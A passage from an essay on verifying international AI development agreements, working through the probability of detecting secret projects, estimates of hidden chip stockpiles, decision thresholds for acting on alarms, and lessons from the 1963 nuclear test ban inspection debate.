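Here p is the chance, before the agency reports anything, that a secret program exists, d is the chance that the agency raises an alarm if one exists, and f is the chance that it raises an alarm if none exists.

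In an invented example, an agency watches 1,000 organizations, of which 50, or 5 percent, have a secret program. It detects 60 percent of the real programs and wrongly flags 10 percent of the innocent organizations. It therefore flags 30 organizations correctly and 95 wrongly, so a flagged organization has a 24 percent chance of having a program. Of the 875 organizations it does not flag, 20, or 2.3 percent, have a program.

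These inputs have some basis in the weapons record. Of the roughly 185 states that joined the nuclear treaty as countries without nuclear weapons, seven (about 4 percent) pursued them anyway. The false alarm rate is close to Miller's 8 percent. The detection rate of 60 percent is lower than the 77 percent at which agencies correctly predicted pursuit, because finding a hidden project is harder than guessing a state's intentions. But 60 percent may still be too high. If detection takes eight years on average and the chance of finding an undetected program is the same every year, an agency would not have a 60 percent chance of having found a program until it was more than seven years old.

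The table below changes one input at a time.

| Inputs | Chance of a program after an alarm | Chance after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% have a program, 60% detection, 10% false alarms | 24% | 2.3% |
| Only 1% have a program | 6% | 0.4% |
| 20% have a program | 60% | 10% |
| 30% detection | 14% | 3.9% |
| 90% detection | 32% | 0.6% |
| 2% false alarms | 61% | 2.1% |
| 30% false alarms | 10% | 2.9% |

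Reducing false alarms makes an alarm more credible than improving detection does, because innocent organizations far outnumber guilty ones. Raising the detection rate from 60 to 90 percent increases the chance that an alarm is right only from 24 to 32 percent, while cutting the false alarm rate from 10 to 2 percent increases it from 24 to 61 percent. A government that wants to trust the absence of an alarm needs better detection, because reducing false alarms barely changes the chance that an organization is innocent when there is no alarm.

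An agency can also strengthen an alarm with a second piece of evidence. In the original example, an alarm is six times as likely if there is a program as if there is not. A second, independent alarm of the same quality would raise the chance of a program from 24 to 65 percent, and a third would raise it to 92 percent. If all three alarms came from the same source, such as Curveball, the chance should stay at 24 percent because the second and third would add no independent evidence.

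Some alarms are stronger evidence than others. It is hard to think of an innocent building that would have produced the photographs of Syria's reactor. Evidence that is 1,000 times as likely with a program as without one would raise the probability of a program from 5 percent to 98 percent. A copied project file that described a forbidden agent might be that strong, if the agency could rule out a forgery. Electricity records would be much weaker evidence.

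### Forecasts built from chip counts

Some AI researchers instead estimate how much computing a state could keep hidden. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a deal between the United States and China, called Plan A, that would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. The project stresses that it is recommending the deal, not predicting it.

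Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a summary by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, reports that the team expects the two countries to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. The largest data centers are too big to hide, and inspectors would find most of the rest through chip companies' sales records. Each country would then move its chips to licensed data centers, where the other's auditors could check them, and auditors in chip factories would track new chips. The team assumes that China hides the remaining 1.5 percent of its chips and uses them for the most dangerous military AI it can build. The team calculates that this project would take more than a decade to give China a decisive advantage.

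Scher, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under the treaty the institute drafted in 2025, but says that "nobody knows". A state might hide chips before the agreement, or someone might buy large numbers of gaming processors and modify them. Scher assumes there would be audits of suppliers, inspections, analysis of satellite images and electricity use, whistleblowers, and checks on what known chips are doing. Scher expects the hidden stock to shrink as chips wear out and inspectors find more of them.

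The two estimates are roughly compatible. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 1.5 percent of that is 30,000. The same share of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips is about 300,000. Both numbers fall within Scher's range, though a later agreement would have to deal with many more chips.

This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because both estimates assume that governments accept extremely intrusive inspections. Scher argues that they would if their leaders understood the danger. But in the weapons record, Iraq accepted such inspections only after losing a war, and the Soviet Union never accepted them at its main military laboratories. The Plan A team also calls its modeling of secret projects a "current best guess" in *additional research for plan a* and says that its members' intuitions differed.

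A count of hidden chips estimates how much computing a violator would have, not the chance of detection. How much that computing matters depends on what the rule prohibits. At the top of Scher's range, 500,000 H100s working as one cluster could repeat a leading 2025 training run in about six days. Plan A and Scher's treaty both aim to prevent superintelligence, on the assumption that it would take far more computing than a small hidden project would have. A rule against agents would have to catch the small project too.

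Detection can look easy in one forecast and nearly impossible in another partly because the forecasts assume projects of different lengths. With an average detection lag of eight years, an agency has a 71 percent chance of finding a ten-year project before it is finished, but only a 1 percent chance for a one-month project. Plan A is therefore fairly safe if it is right that a secret project would take more than a decade.

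That estimate depends on algorithms not improving too much. Commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, one reader argued that researchers will probably discover a method efficient enough to create superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing, so a small laboratory is unlikely to make such a discovery. Astral Codex Ten concedes part of the objection in its summary, saying that agreements between countries that distrust each other become impossible once dangerous AI needs only the hardware of a university laboratory, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

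The authorities could try to measure this danger directly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes a proposal to run a closely supervised "shadow" project with only as many chips as a secret project might have, and see how far it gets. This would replace some of the guesswork about how long a violator would need. Scher has mixed feelings about the proposal because the supervised project might create the very system that the agreement was meant to prevent.

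### How sure a government should be before it acts

A government that receives an alarm has to decide whether a 24 percent chance is enough to act on. Let F be the cost of acting against an innocent target, and M the cost of ignoring a real program. If p is now the chance that the program is real, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and doing nothing has an expected cost of pM. The government should act if

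pM > (1 − p)F

Moving the terms that contain p to one side gives p(F + M) > F, so the threshold is

p > F / (F + M)

The table below applies this to the invented agency above. Its alarms are right 24 percent of the time, and when it raises no alarm, there is still a 2.3 percent chance that a secret program exists.

| Cost of ignoring a real program, compared with a false alarm | Act above | After an alarm | After silence |
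|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | Wait | Wait |
| 3 times as high | 25% | Wait, narrowly | Wait |
| 10 times as high | 9% | Act | Wait |
| 100 times as high | 1% | Act | Act |

The last row is troubling because the government would act against organizations even though its agency had found nothing on them. People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone think the ratio is much higher than 100. Scher expects leaders who shared this belief to demand that other countries prove they were not developing dangerous AI, and to threaten to destroy their AI infrastructure if they did not. Iraq's experience in 2002 suggests that even an innocent state might be unable to prove its innocence.

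The formula is too simple for such extreme cases. It treats F as fixed, but attacking one innocent country after another would do more harm each time and might start a war. It also assumes that acting always stops a real program. If acting works only with probability s, the threshold becomes F / (F + sM). Suppose ignoring a real program does ten times as much harm as a false alarm. If acting is certain to work, the government should act when the probability that the program is real exceeds 9 percent. If acting works only one time in ten, perhaps because the developers have already copied the model to other sites, the threshold rises to 50 percent. Late detection therefore makes action harder to justify, even when the agency is just as confident that the program is real.

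Governments also have less harmful options than force. Asking for an inspection does little harm if the target is innocent, so a weak suspicion can justify it. An air strike needs much stronger evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ignoring a real program does 100 units of harm, a wrongly requested inspection does 2, and a mistaken air strike does 100. Suppose also, for simplicity, that either response would stop a real program. An inspection is then justified if the chance that the program is real is above about 2 percent, and a strike if it is above 50 percent. An alarm that is right 24 percent of the time would justify the inspection but not the strike.

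President Bush's refusal to bomb the Syrian reactor shows why the choice is rarely just between acting and waiting. If he had put the chance of a weapons program at 89 percent, as in the earlier illustration, the formula would imply that he thought a mistaken attack more than eight times as bad as ignoring a real program. But he could also try diplomacy, which he may have hoped would stop the reactor without the risk of a mistaken attack. Olmert, who feared for Israel's existence, thought waiting was much worse than Bush did, so the two leaders could have different thresholds for attacking even if they agreed on every fact about the building.

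### Three inspections or seven

The same problem arose in the test ban talks of 1963, when negotiators disputed whether to allow three inspections a year or seven. Instruments that record earthquakes could not always tell an underground test from a natural tremor, so inspectors would have had to visit some of the suspicious places. Each visit would also have given them a chance to spy. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

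The experts could have calculated the chance that inspectors would catch a secret test. As an invented example, suppose instruments record 50 unexplained tremors in a year, and five of them are secret tests. If inspectors choose which tremors to investigate at random, three visits have a 28 percent chance of catching at least one test, and seven have a 55 percent chance. The experts could also have improved these odds by ruling out some of the tremors. But they could not have calculated whether a 28 percent chance of exposure would deter the Soviet Union, or whether the extra protection from four more visits was worth giving up the treaty.

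Political opponents can also exploit the doubt. In the test ban debate, experts pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Nobody was sure how well this would work, because that depended on the rock, how the cavity was built and what other traces the work would leave. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, writes that opponents of a ban assumed hiding a test would be easy and treated any remaining chance of cheating as unacceptable. Supporters emphasized how hard hiding a test would be and what a cheat would risk if caught.

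Opponents of an AI agreement could use the hidden cluster of 100 chips in the same way. It is a real weakness in any rule against agents, but they could cite it to reject every possible agreement, including one that reliably caught large projects. Daley suggests that governments agree in advance on which kinds of cheating to test for, have independent experts repeat the tests, and publish the range of uncertainty even where the methods must stay secret. The Group of Scientific Experts set a precedent by developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That work took two decades, and Daley thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises before any treaty talks begin.
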